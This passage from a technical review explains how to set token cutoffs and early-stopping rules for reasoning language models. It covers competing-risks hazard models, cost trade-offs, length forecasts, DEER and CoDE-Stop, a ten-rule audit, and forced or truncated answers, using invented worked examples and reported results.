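| 1,000–2,000 | 580 | 290 | 40 | 50% | 7% |
| 2,000–3,000 | 250 | 75 | 50 | 30% | 20% |
| 3,000–4,000 | 125 | 20 | 30 | 16% | 24% |

The other 75 responses reach the cutoff. They count as running in all four blocks and then leave the data without counting as right or wrong. Excluding them entirely would distort the hazards. The last block would start with only 50 responses, and its wrong hazard would rise from 24% to 60%.

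With smooth hazards *h*₁ for right endings and *h*₂ for wrong ones, the chance that a response is still running at length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [*h*₁(*u*) + *h*₂(*u*)] d*u*)

and the chance that it has finished right by then is

*F*₁(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ *S*(*u*) *h*₁(*u*) d*u*

The formula for *F*₂, the chance of a wrong ending, is the same except that *h*₂ replaces *h*₁ after *S*(*u*). *F*₁, *F*₂ and *S* always add up to 1, so a single fitted model covers every cutoff up to the highest one in the data. Testing lower cutoffs on recorded responses assumes that the reasoning model would have written the same text under a lower limit, which is reasonable as long as it isn't told the limit.

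In Jiang and colleagues' version, each hazard depends on the question's text, the length so far and the model. They fitted it to 1,400 MATH questions and tested it on 1,387 others, with thinking mode off. Including the question's text reduced the prediction error by only 6.4%.

In all ten models, the right hazard rose early and then fell. In the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and Gemma4 31B, the wrong hazard eventually overtook it, so a response still running at that length was more likely to finish wrong than right over the next stretch of tokens. In the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models and Gemma4 26B, the wrong hazard stayed low, and most failures were responses that ran out of tokens. Qwen3.5 9B, for example, had nearly five times as many unfinished responses as wrong ones. For a model like that, a low cutoff filters out few errors and may cut off many responses that would have finished right.

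### When another block of tokens is worth its cost

The hazards make it possible to put a price on a cutoff. Let *v* be the value of a right answer, *w* the harm from a wrong one and *c* the cost of a token, and let an unfinished response be worth nothing. If *L*(*C*) is the average number of tokens used under the cutoff, then

value(*C*) = *v* × *F*₁(*C*) − *w* × *F*₂(*C*) − *c* × *L*(*C*)

Jiang and colleagues use this expression without the penalty for wrong answers. Raising the cutoff by one token affects only the responses still running, a share *S*(*C*) of the total. It changes the value by

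*S*(*C*) × [*v* × *h*₁(*C*) − *w* × *h*₂(*C*) − *c*]

where the hazards are now rates per token. More tokens are therefore worth their cost as long as *v* × *h*₁ is greater than *w* × *h*₂ + *c*.

The same calculation works in blocks. Assume that responses finishing within a block use half of it on average. In the invented example, the cost of each block is then:

| Tokens | Tokens used by all running responses | Tokens per right answer |
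|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | 790,000 | 1,975 |
| 1,000–2,000 | 415,000 | 1,431 |
| 2,000–3,000 | 187,500 | 2,500 |
| 3,000–4,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 |

If a right answer is worth the price of 4,000 tokens and wrong answers do no harm, the first three blocks are worth generating and the fourth isn't. If a right answer is worth 10,000 tokens, the fourth block is worth generating too, because its 20 right answers are worth 200,000 tokens and it uses 100,000. But if each wrong answer also does harm equal to 5,000 tokens, the block's 30 wrong answers reduce its benefit by 150,000, to 50,000. That is less than the 100,000 tokens it uses, so the best cutoff is back at 3,000.

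Putting the cutoff in the second block, where the right hazard peaks, would give up 95 right answers, 75 of which require only 2,500 tokens each. Jiang and colleagues warn against using the peak to choose a cutoff for this reason.

Looking only one block ahead can also lead to a bad cutoff. If a model needs 1,500 tokens to answer anything, its first block produces no right answers, but stopping there would lose every right answer it could have produced later. *OS-Pruner* (2026), a method for shortening traces, therefore compares the value of stopping now with the value of continuing and then making the best choice at every later point. For a fixed cutoff, it is enough to calculate value(*C*) for every candidate and choose the one with the highest value.

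Continuing past the cutoff is less valuable if responses can be forced to give an answer there. Suppose that 20% of the responses still running at any point would give a right answer if forced. Stopping at 3,000 tokens then gives 25 right answers from the 125 responses still running. Continuing to 4,000 gives 20 right answers from responses that finish, plus 15 from the 75 still running at the end. The extra block therefore adds ten right answers instead of 20, and uses 10,000 tokens for each one added.

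In one set of traces from *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), forced answers showed that 34 traces reached a right answer late, 11 had a right answer and lost it, and 253 already had the right answer and kept it. Continuing every trace gained more right answers than it lost, but most of the traces could have stopped early and still been right.

A fixed cutoff is based on the average hazard for all responses of a given length, so it applies the same limit to those that are close to an answer and those that are stuck. As Wang points out, the decision to continue comes before anyone knows the outcome, so a block of tokens can be well worth generating even if it ends in failure.

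### Choosing a model and a cutoff together

Jiang and colleagues used their fitted model to choose both a language model and a cutoff for each question before generation. There were 80 options: ten models, each with eight cutoffs from 256 to 4,096 tokens. They compared the result with sending every question to Gemma4 31B, the most accurate of the ten, at the full 4,096:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Cost saving |
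|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Gemma4 31B | 97.30% | 2.38% | 0.32% | none |
| Fixed random mix, ignoring the question | 96.42% | 2.58% | 1.00% | 20.38% |
| Copying what worked on similar questions | 96.41% | 2.12% | 1.47% | 43.95% |
| Competing-risks model | 96.42% | 2.46% | 1.12% | 53.39% |

The competing-risks model cut the cost by more than half and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. But the saving depends on invented prices, based mainly on how many parameters each model uses per token. These prices made Gemma4 31B about 11 times as expensive per token as Qwen3.6 35B, which uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token. When Jiang and colleagues removed the parameter counts from the prices, the saving fell to between 5.55% and 11.73%, and accuracy dropped by more than their one-point limit.

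The saving also came mainly from using cheaper models. Most choices kept the full cutoff of 4,096 tokens, and the random mix gave the same result without the lower cutoffs.

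## Stopping on predicted length and on other signals

A fixed cutoff allows the same number of tokens for a grade-school problem and an olympiad problem. An operator could instead set a separate limit for each question by predicting how long the response should be. Other stopping rules are based on the trace itself, usually on whether the model has settled on an answer.

### Forecasts from the prompt

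Before a model writes anything, it computes hidden states for every token of the prompt, and these contain some information about how long the response will be. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, use them in a method called Entropy-Guided Token Pooling (EGTP). It takes a weighted average of the prompt's hidden states, with more weight on tokens where the entropy *H* of the model's next-token probabilities is high:

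weight of token *i* = exp(*H*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*H*ⱼ)

For three tokens with entropies of 0, 1 and 2, the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. A small network then assigns a probability to each of 20 length ranges, and the forecast is the probability-weighted average of their midpoints. On a benchmark of long documents, reasoning tasks and responses recorded during reinforcement learning, EGTP's forecasts were off by an average of 110.75 tokens, compared with 146.42 for the next-best method.

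The length of a response can't be predicted exactly from the prompt, because random sampling produces responses of different lengths to the same prompt. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses from Llama 3.1 8B to each GSM8K test question. The length of a response differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. Their prediction from the hidden state at the end of the prompt was off by 42.3 tokens, so a better predictor could have reduced the error only a little.

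### Forecasts during generation

A predictor can also estimate at every token how many are left. Xie and colleagues' version, Progressive Length Prediction (PLP), combines the prompt's weighted average with the hidden states of the tokens written so far.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, train a separate language model to make this estimate. Remaining lengths range from a few tokens to more than 32,000, so they convert the number of tokens left, *n*, into a value between −1 and 0:

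*G* = −(1 − *γ*ⁿ), which converts back as *n* = log(1 + *G*) / log *γ*

Here *γ* is a constant slightly below 1. The conversion makes forecasts too short when the length is uncertain. With *γ* = 0.999, 1,000 remaining tokens give a value of −0.632 and 5,000 give −0.993. If a trace is equally likely to have 1,000 or 5,000 tokens left, the average value is −0.813, which converts back to about 1,675 tokens, although the average remaining length is 3,000. A stopping rule that used these forecasts without correction would stop too many responses.

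The 32-billion-parameter version of the Length Value Model forecast response length from the prompt with an average error of 9.8% on mathematics, 14.9% on code and 17.1% on general instructions. In a comparison with the entropy-guided methods, the Length Value Model had an error of 26.90% against their 32.56% for forecasts from the prompt, and 15.10% against their 26.71% for forecasts during generation.

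*OUTLETS* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts length from the hidden states of the small draft model used in speculative decoding, which already has to predict several tokens ahead. A small network converts those states into a number of tokens. On ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, the average error fell from 80.6 to 67.6 tokens as generation went on.

Merzouk and colleagues use the simplest method, a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. The table gives its average error for Llama 3.1 8B, in tokens, over all positions in the responses:

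| Forecast of tokens remaining | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number every time | 70.2 | 151.2 | 172.5 |
| Countdown from the prompt's forecast | 44.0 | 123.3 | 123.3 |
| New forecast at every token | 36.6 | 109.9 | 123.6 |

Unlike a countdown, a new forecast of the remaining tokens can be higher than the last. In 1,287 GSM8K responses, Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" 55 times, and the forecast rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at those points, compared with a fall of 0.7 at comparable positions elsewhere. The hidden state may reflect the extra work ahead, or the probe may have learned to raise its forecast whenever "Wait" appears. In one example, chosen as an illustration, the forecast rose from 71 to 277 tokens when about 800 remained, which was closer but still far too low.

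These forecasts have had little testing on very long responses, which matter most for a cutoff. Wen and colleagues dropped responses of more than 2,048 tokens, and Merzouk and colleagues dropped those that never finished. EGTP and OUTLETS were designed to help servers schedule requests, which doesn't require knowing whether an answer is right. None of these four papers tests whether a long forecast, or a response longer than its forecast, signals a wrong answer. Anyone with graded responses and their forecasts could easily test this by comparing the AUROC of the forecast, the actual length and the ratio of the two as predictors of error.

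### Refusing or rerouting questions with long forecasts

An operator can use a forecast before generation, by refusing questions that seem likely to take too long or sending them to another model. Suppose a model would answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the limit on the forecast is 8,000 tokens:

| Forecast | Would be right | Would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8,000 tokens | 730 | 120 |
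| Over 8,000 tokens | 70 | 80 |

Refusing the 150 questions predicted to need long responses prevents 80 wrong answers but also 70 correct ones. Accuracy is 85.9% on the remaining questions, up from 80% on the full set.

Refusal uses no tokens on these questions, whereas a cutoff uses 8,000 on each response before stopping it. But refusal also causes false stops that a cutoff would avoid, because length forecasts are sometimes wrong. If 25 of the 70 right responses would have finished within 8,000 tokens, a cutoff would have kept those 25.

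Rerouting gives more right answers if the other model gets more than 70 of the 150 questions right. At 60% accuracy, the other model would get 90 right, for a total of 820. The operator still pays for the other model on the 70 questions that the original model would have answered correctly.

### Stopping responses that outrun their forecast

A 6,000-token response is suspicious if the forecast was 1,000 tokens, but not if it was 5,000. A rule can account for this by stopping a response when it reaches a fixed multiple of its original forecast. An updated forecast would work less well because it may rise as the response gets longer.

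If the forecast for the question about 2019⁸ + 1 was 1,500 tokens and the rule stops responses at twice the forecast, the cutoff is 3,000 tokens. Of the three responses, the correct one finishes at 1,478 tokens. The wrong one would have ended at 3,032, so stopping it prevents a wrong answer but saves only 32 tokens. The rule also stops the third response, which was testing primes one by one. That would be a false stop if the response was going to reach the correct answer, 97.

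Suppose 5% of right responses and 30% of wrong ones run past twice their forecast length. If the model is right 80% of the time, the rule stops 40 right responses and 60 wrong ones in every 1,000. As with a fixed cutoff, a larger share of the stopped responses would be right if the model were more accurate. The conformal method for fixed cutoffs can also set the multiple of the forecast if it ranks responses by the ratio of length to forecast instead of by length.

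### Errors that come before the extra length

Length may give a warning only long after a trace has gone wrong. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro checked each part of the traces that DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model generated for AMC and AIME problems. More than 85% of the points where valid reasoning turned invalid fell in the first 30% of the trace, and most of the extra length came afterwards.

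The extra length makes errors look earlier on this scale. An error at token 2,000 is halfway through a trace of 4,000 tokens but only a tenth of the way through one of 20,000. Even so, a rule that detected the error could trigger thousands of tokens before the length became unusual. In more than 20% of the failures, at least one new continuation from the last valid step reached the right answer, so some of these traces could also have been rescued.

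### DEER: stopping on a confident trial answer

Most rules that read the trace don't look for errors. They ask the model for an answer at intervals and stop when it seems final. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, introduced one of the best known, DEER:

1. Let the model reason until it writes a word such as "Wait", which often marks a change of direction.
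2. Replace that word with a prompt for the final answer, and let the model write a trial answer.
3. At each position in the trial answer, take the probability of the most likely token, and average these probabilities to get the confidence.
4. If the confidence is above a threshold, end the trace and let the model give its answer. Otherwise, delete the trial answer and continue the trace from where it was.

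For example, a trial answer with token probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.80 has a confidence of 0.92. With a threshold of 0.95, the trace would continue.

In the first tests, on four distilled DeepSeek models, DEER shortened traces by about 30% to 43% and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. The published version, *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026), reports traces 19.1% to 80.1% shorter and accuracy 0.3% to 5.0% higher across 11 models and 10 benchmarks.

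Confidence is a less reliable signal in models that often assign high confidence to wrong trial answers. Qwen3 models do this, so DEER stops their reasoning only if they also generate the end-of-reasoning marker themselves after the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500 and found lower accuracy with confidence alone than with the marker alone.

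### CoDE-Stop: giving up on unstable traces

DEER can't stop a trace in which the model never becomes confident, and such traces can be very long. On AIME problems, Qwen3-4B's right traces averaged 12,000 tokens and its wrong ones more than 25,000, according to Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*. Their rule, CoDE-Stop, has a second condition for these traces:

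1. At each "Wait", get a trial answer and its confidence *c*, much as DEER does.
2. Stop if the confidence reaches a threshold, which is 0.925 at the first step and 0.95 from then on.
3. Otherwise, mark step *i* as unstable if 2*c*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ₋₁ is below 0.55, which happens when confidence is low or has dropped sharply.
4. Add up the weights of all the unstable steps so far. If *T*ᵢ is the number of tokens written by step *i* and *T*ₖ the number written by the current step, the weight of step *i* is ln(*T*ₖ/*T*ᵢ) + 1.
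5. Stop if this total reaches a second threshold, *τ*.

Here is an invented trace with *τ* = 3.5:

| Step | Tokens so far | Confidence | 2*c*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ₋₁ | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.60 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.55 | 0.50, unstable | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.30, unstable | 2.69 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.45 | 0.40, unstable | 4.14 |

The rule stops this trace at step 5. The total also rose at step 3, even though that step was stable, because the weight of an unstable step grows as the trace gets longer. The rule therefore depends partly on length. When Hosseini and colleagues rescaled the weights to add up to 1, which removes the effect of length, the rule saved almost no tokens.

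They also tested whether length could replace the second condition, by combining DEER with a limit of 40 steps. This combination used fewer tokens on wrong traces than DEER alone, and CoDE-Stop used even fewer at the same accuracy. But they tried only the 40-step limit, which is high given that Qwen3-4B averages 14.4 steps on AIME. A lower limit, tuned as carefully as *τ*, might have done better.

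The full results, averaged over four sets of tests, show small differences between the two rules. Tokens include those spent on trial answers:

| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | CoDE-Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.4%, 8,344 tokens | 77.4%, 6,294 | 76.9%, 5,960 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3%, 7,532 tokens | 79.6%, 4,684 | 78.1%, 4,287 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 66.0%, 7,514 tokens | 64.2%, 6,292 | 63.3%, 5,848 |
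| Nemotron Nano 8B | 73.2%, 5,729 tokens | 72.0%, 4,830 | 71.3%, 4,622 |

CoDE-Stop used 4% to 8% fewer tokens than DEER and was 0.5 to 1.5 points less accurate. DEER lost accuracy on all four models, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported gains. The two studies used different models, but the treatment of truncated responses may also matter. Hosseini and colleagues forced an answer whenever full reasoning reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens, so DEER had no advantage simply from producing an answer.

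### A single budget as the baseline

A stopping rule that uses signals from the trace should save more than the simplest alternative, stopping every trace at the same length and forcing an answer. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) compared the two, allowing each rule false stops on at most 5% of all questions. A false stop occurs when early stopping gets a question wrong that full reasoning gets right.

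A rule passes only if it loses so few calibration questions that a true loss rate above 5% is implausible. With 99 calibration questions, it can lose at most one, because a rule with a true loss rate of 5% would lose one or none only 3.9% of the time.

One of their examples shows how easily early stopping can lose a question. Two people's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and Qwen3-32B has to work out the older one's age in ten years. The correct answer is 109, and the full trace had 1,060 tokens. These are the forced answers along the way:

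| Tokens of reasoning | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

A rule that stopped when two answers in a row matched would wrongly return 99, the older person's current age. Requiring three matching answers in a row would give the right answer, but only at 1,024 tokens, when the trace was nearly over.

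Dong and colleagues tested 15 combinations of four open-weight models and five benchmarks. They adapted four single-signal rules, including one based on DEER's confidence and one based on matching answers. Choosing among them saved fewer tokens than a single budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. A signal that sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer needs a strict threshold to stay within the 5% limit, and a strict threshold stops few traces early.

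They also trained a classifier on eight features, including the tokens used so far, the confidence and stability of the forced answers, and how often words such as "wait" appear. It learned to predict whether stopping would lose the question. If full reasoning would get the question wrong anyway, stopping counts as safe even when the forced answer is wrong. Here are the tokens saved in four of the combinations:

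| Model and test | Single budget | One signal | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 33.6% | 38.5% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 13.7% | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 31.1% | 16.6% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Pro | 33.4% | 25.6% | 19.2% |

Over all 15 combinations, the classifier saved 22.7% of tokens on average and the single budget saved 20.5%. The budget did well on MMLU-Pro because the models got 18% to 41% of the questions wrong even with full reasoning. Stopping early on those questions can't lose a correct answer, so cutting their long traces saves tokens without risking a false stop.

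The classifier's advantage on mathematics also depends on forced answers being cheap. It required one at up to 14 points in a trace, and some providers charge for re-sending the earlier text each time. For the two Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500, the advantage disappeared once the price of a re-sent token reached between 2.6% and 7.9% of the price of a generated one.

Both kinds of rule should be recalibrated before use on a new task. In 18 of 44 cases, a rule calibrated on one benchmark lost more than 5% of the questions on another.

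### Ten stopping rules on the same traces

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, an audit by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), compares ten stopping rules on five models and eight tests. The models are gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 4 E4B, two small Qwen3.5 models and a version of Qwen3-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each question, the researchers saved one full trace of up to 32,000 tokens and replayed it under every rule, so that differences in the traces couldn't favour any rule.

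The accuracies are for gpt-oss-20b. The mathematics and science score combines five tests, the code score is from LiveCodeBench, and the factual questions come from TruthfulQA and HaluEval. Nguyen and colleagues left three rules out of the code test because they need complete trial answers, which take a lot of compute to generate for programs.

| Method | What it reads | Mathematics and science | Code | Factual questions |
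|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight stop | the answer key | 89.4% | 62.4% | 70.3% |
| Full reasoning | nothing | 82.4% | 51.0% | 61.1% |
| No reasoning | nothing | 38.1% | 38.5% | 53.6% |
| Statistical Early Exit | signs of uncertainty | 82.4% | 51.4% | 60.9% |
| PUMA | redundant steps, trial answers | 79.9% | not tested | 60.5% |
| DEER | confidence in a trial answer | 77.3% | 52.8% | 59.4% |
| EntroCut | entropy | 77.3% | 47.8% | 59.5% |
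| Answer Convergence | matching trial answers | 74.1% | not tested | 60.9% |
| DynaSor | matching trial answers | 70.9% | not tested | 61.0% |
| DTSR-1 | the model's view of whether it has reasoned enough | 70.4% | 46.4% | 60.0% |
| Thought Calibration | hidden states | 66.1% | 45.8% | 60.2% |
| CoDE-Stop | changes in confidence | 60.1% | 42.4% | 59.3% |
| TERMINATOR | hidden states | 45.0% | 41.0% | 54.9% |

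On mathematics and science, no stopping rule beat full reasoning. Only Statistical Early Exit matched it, and it saved few tokens. The hindsight stop is the shortest budget, from a fixed set, that gives a correct answer, so it includes lucky answers and overstates what a real rule could achieve.

CoDE-Stop's loss of 22 points is far larger than the 1.5 to 5.2 points it lost in its developers' tests. The settings may explain this. Hosseini and colleagues tuned *τ* separately for each model, with values from 3.3 to 35 for one set of competition problems. They then rescaled *τ* for each benchmark according to the average number of steps. Nguyen and colleagues used default settings, and a value that suits one model could stop another far too early. On Gemma 4 E4B, CoDE-Stop was only 1.9 points less accurate than full reasoning.

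Nguyen and colleagues score each stopping rule on both accuracy and token use. They calculate the share of the accuracy gap between no reasoning and the hindsight stop that the rule closes, then multiply it by the ratio of the hindsight stop's token count to the rule's, with the ratio capped at 1. On mathematics and science with gpt-oss-20b, DEER scored 0.381, CoDE-Stop 0.254 and Statistical Early Exit 0.191.

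The rules were less useful outside mathematics and science. On code, the best score was below 0.15 for every model except Gemma. On factual questions, stopping early could be worse than not reasoning at all. Qwen3.5-4B got 52.4% right without reasoning and 46.5% with DEER.

For most rules, the most common failure was stopping before the trace had reached a reliable answer. Fewer failures came from traces that had already gone from a right answer to a wrong one, or that kept switching between the two.

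### Stopping at random points

The audit also tested whether right answers are lost as a trace continues or the changes are due to chance in sampling. Nguyen and colleagues stopped traces at random points and sampled eight answers at each. They compared the results with a model in which the chance of a right answer never falls as reasoning continues. With only eight samples per point, some later points would look worse than earlier ones even under that model.

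Accuracy rose on average with more reasoning, but the drops from earlier to later points were 1.17 percentage points larger than chance would produce. The largest excess was 3.55 points, for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA. Models therefore lose some right answers as they reason longer, but the effect is small compared with the accuracy lost under many stopping rules.

A second measure is how often a right answer from a stopping rule was followed by a wrong answer at a later stop on the same trace. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate was 0.83% on AIME 2026 and 13.33% on GPQA-Diamond. Lucky guesses are far more common on GPQA-Diamond, which probably explains part of the difference.

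### Reasoning that continues after the stop

Most of these rules end a trace by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker, but the model may go on reasoning in what should be its final answer. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, counted how often a model later wrote a second end marker, which suggests that it had not treated the inserted one as the end. These are averages over five benchmarks:

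| Model | DEER | DynaSor |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

Koh and colleagues examined the 14-billion-parameter distilled model on MATH more closely. A second marker never appeared when the model had ended its own trace. It was rare when DEER had cut less than a fifth of the trace, but appeared about 40% of the time when DEER had cut more than 90%.

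Reasoning that continues after the stop can cancel much of the token savings. In this model's eight affected AIME responses under DEER, the median response ran for 4,674 tokens before the second marker and 463 after it. A fair measure of savings therefore has to include every token after the stop.

A model that keeps reasoning after an inserted stop marker can also hide a false stop, because it may still reach the right answer. Koh and colleagues made the model pay more attention to the marker, so it continued less often. Among the 99 MATH responses that had continued, the share with a second marker fell from 100% to 19.2%, but accuracy also fell, from 91.9% to 79.8%. Some of those answers had been right only because the model ignored the stop. Accuracy over all 500 questions barely changed because the other responses improved.

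Nguyen and colleagues searched the final answers for stray markers and for words such as "wait" and "hmm". After very early stops, nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers contained at least one, compared with about a fifth of Gemma's and almost none of gpt-oss-20b's. These words can also appear in ordinary answers, so the counts are approximate.

### Right answers with weaker support

A right answer after an early stop may come with too little reasoning for a reader to check it. Nguyen and colleagues had a DeepSeek model score how well the remaining trace supported the final answer, from 10 to 100. These are the average scores for right answers on GPQA-Diamond and TruthfulQA:

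| Model and test | Full reasoning | Change with DEER | Change with TERMINATOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA-Diamond | 85.2 | −18.9 | −59.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, TruthfulQA | 88.8 | −9.8 | −60.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, GPQA-Diamond | 92.2 | −4.5 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TruthfulQA | 93.7 | −27.0 | −27.6 |

Some loss is expected because a shorter trace has less room for an argument. The loss matters little if only the answer counts, but if a person or another model reads the trace to decide whether to trust the answer, early stopping removes some of the evidence they need. Full reasoning isn't always well supported either. Among full-reasoning outputs that scored below 50, the judge found missing steps in 36.1% and a conflict between the trace and the final answer in 49.0%.

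## Handling responses that reach the cutoff

When a response reaches the cutoff, the operator has paid for every token of an unfinished trace. The operator's next step affects whether the user gets a right answer, a wrong one or none, and how much more the response costs.

### The options at the limit

Returning nothing uses no extra tokens and adds no wrong answers, but it gives up every question the model could still have answered. Abstaining also gives no answer, but it tells the user so, and a person or another program can then take over. An operator can also abstain selectively by forcing an answer and withholding it if the model's confidence is low.

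To force an answer, the software adds the marker that closes the reasoning trace, often with a sentence such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and the model continues from there. This usually takes a few hundred tokens. The forced answer may be wrong but look like any other answer.

A retry discards the trace and generates a new one. That helps if the first attempt was unusually long for its question, but not if the question needs more tokens than the cutoff allows. This is why extra attempts at a low cutoff added little in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues.

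Extending the limit keeps the work done so far, but it yields few additional correct answers if the original limit was already generous, and a response stuck in a loop will waste all the extra tokens.

Here is an invented example with 100 responses that reached a cutoff of 8,000 tokens:

| Option | Right | Wrong | No answer | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
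| Force an answer | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Force, then withhold doubtful answers | 30 | 15 | 55 | 40,000 |
| Retry with the same cutoff | 25 | 15 | 60 | 680,000 |
| Extend to 16,000 tokens | 45 | 25 | 30 | 520,000 |
| Pass the trace to another model | 50 | 50 | 0 | depends on the model |

If wrong answers do no harm, forcing an answer is more efficient than extending the response, because it uses 1,000 extra tokens per right answer compared with about 11,600. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, forcing every answer is worse than returning nothing, and withholding only the doubtful answers is better than either.

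An operator who can read the trace can check it for a loop before deciding whether to extend it, force an answer or retry. In the study by Twist and colleagues, most coding traces that ran out of tokens contained a loop, but 99% of the traces that passed 16,000 tokens and still produced an answer had none. A long trace without a loop is therefore the better candidate for an extension. For a looping trace, forcing an answer or retrying makes more sense. The retry needs a temperature above 0, because at 0 it would usually reproduce the same loop.

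### How forced answers fare

A model can often answer correctly well before its trace ends. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) took the traces that DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model wrote for MATH-500, cut them short, and added a statement that the model had enough information to answer. The model kept over 90% of its right answers when given the first 75% of each trace, about three-quarters when given the first half, and nearly half when given the first quarter.

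Some wrong answers also became right, and more did so as the cut moved earlier. Han and colleagues conclude that limiting the reasoning appropriately improves overall accuracy, but this is unlikely for a model that is already accurate. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and 90% of those answers stay right after a cut. It loses nine right answers, so nine of the ten it originally got wrong would have to become right for accuracy to stay the same.

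Cutting every trace at the same percentage is also less severe than a real cutoff. A fixed token limit leaves short traces whole and may stop a very long one when it has barely started. The questions it affects are also harder on average, so retention figures like these are a poor guide to how accurate forced answers will be at a cutoff.

Twist and colleagues tested fixed limits on reasoning length in coding tasks, where a trace that fills the output allowance leaves no room for a program. They stopped seven models' reasoning at limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens, in steps of 4,000, and left the rest of the 32,000-token allowance for the answer. Averaged over six sets of tasks, NVIDIA's CodeReason-7B gained almost 20 points over unrestricted reasoning. Qwen3-8B, OLMo3-7B and a distilled Llama model also improved with a suitable limit, and the larger Qwen3 models matched or slightly exceeded their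 unrestricted scores.

No single limit suited every model. OpenReason-7B did best with a limit of 0, meaning no trace. Most of the others improved steeply over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off, though several kept improving at higher limits on the hardest programming tasks. Much of the gain probably came from responses that would otherwise have contained no program. These fail every test, so forcing an answer can only help. Twist and colleagues also picked each model's best limit after seeing the results, so a limit chosen in advance would produce a smaller gain.

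Forcing answers also greatly reduced token use. Under its best limit, the distilled Llama model's average output fell from about 15,000 tokens to 7,900, and its tokens per right answer from about 300,000 to 61,000. The 300,000 is an average over six sets of tasks, so one set with very few right answers can raise it sharply. Dividing the 15,000-token average by the model's average accuracy of 29% gives about 52,000 tokens per right answer.

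Asking the model to be brief was less dependable. An instruction to use at most 8,000 reasoning tokens substantially reduced the share of traces over that limit only for OLMo3-7B, from 36% to 22%. Two instructions to be brief, with no token limit, lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 17 to 19 points, although it seldom ran out of tokens even without these instructions.

### Truncated reasoning against no reasoning

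Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) report in *Broken Chains* that cutting off a model's reasoning can make it less accurate than not reasoning at all. They measured how many tokens four models normally used on mathematics problems, then limited them to a share of that number. On AIME problems, Gemini 3 Flash got 17% right with 10% of its usual tokens, compared with 67% when instructed to answer without reasoning.

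Su, Purushothaman and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads the model. However, *Broken Chains* describes a token cap but no step that makes the model answer when it reaches the cap. Many of the failures may therefore be responses with no answer, which wouldn't show whether the model was misled. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0% at the same 10% budget, as one would expect if they never got to an answer.

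The comparison has other weaknesses. Each condition's token budget was a fraction of its own normal response length, so the two Gemini scores come from different numbers of tokens. The percentages are also consistent with a test of only 30 problems. Grok 4.1 still got 83% right with a tenth of its usual tokens, so either the smaller budget hurts it far less than the other models or the cap didn't cover all of its reasoning.

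When researchers force a model to answer, it is usually more accurate with a truncated reasoning trace than with none. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Average accuracy was 53.4% when the models had to answer straight away and 65.5% when they had to answer after at most 500 tokens of reasoning.

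Answering straight away is a weak alternative, but with thinking mode off, many models still write a short solution before the answer. This can easily beat a truncated trace, as it did for Qwen3-8B in the GSM8K run by Nie and colleagues. An operator who knows the limit will be tight should try this mode first. It is less accurate on harder work, though. Without its trace, Qwen3-32B's accuracy was 25 points lower on LiveCodeBench and 30 points lower on another set of competitive programming problems.

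### Passing the trace to another model

The model that wrote the trace doesn't have to be the one that answers. Wang and colleagues also gave the truncated traces to Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. Jev scores a fixed set of options and picks one without writing any text, which makes it very cheap. It saw the question, the options and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of the trace. Responses that finished within the cutoff kept their own answers:

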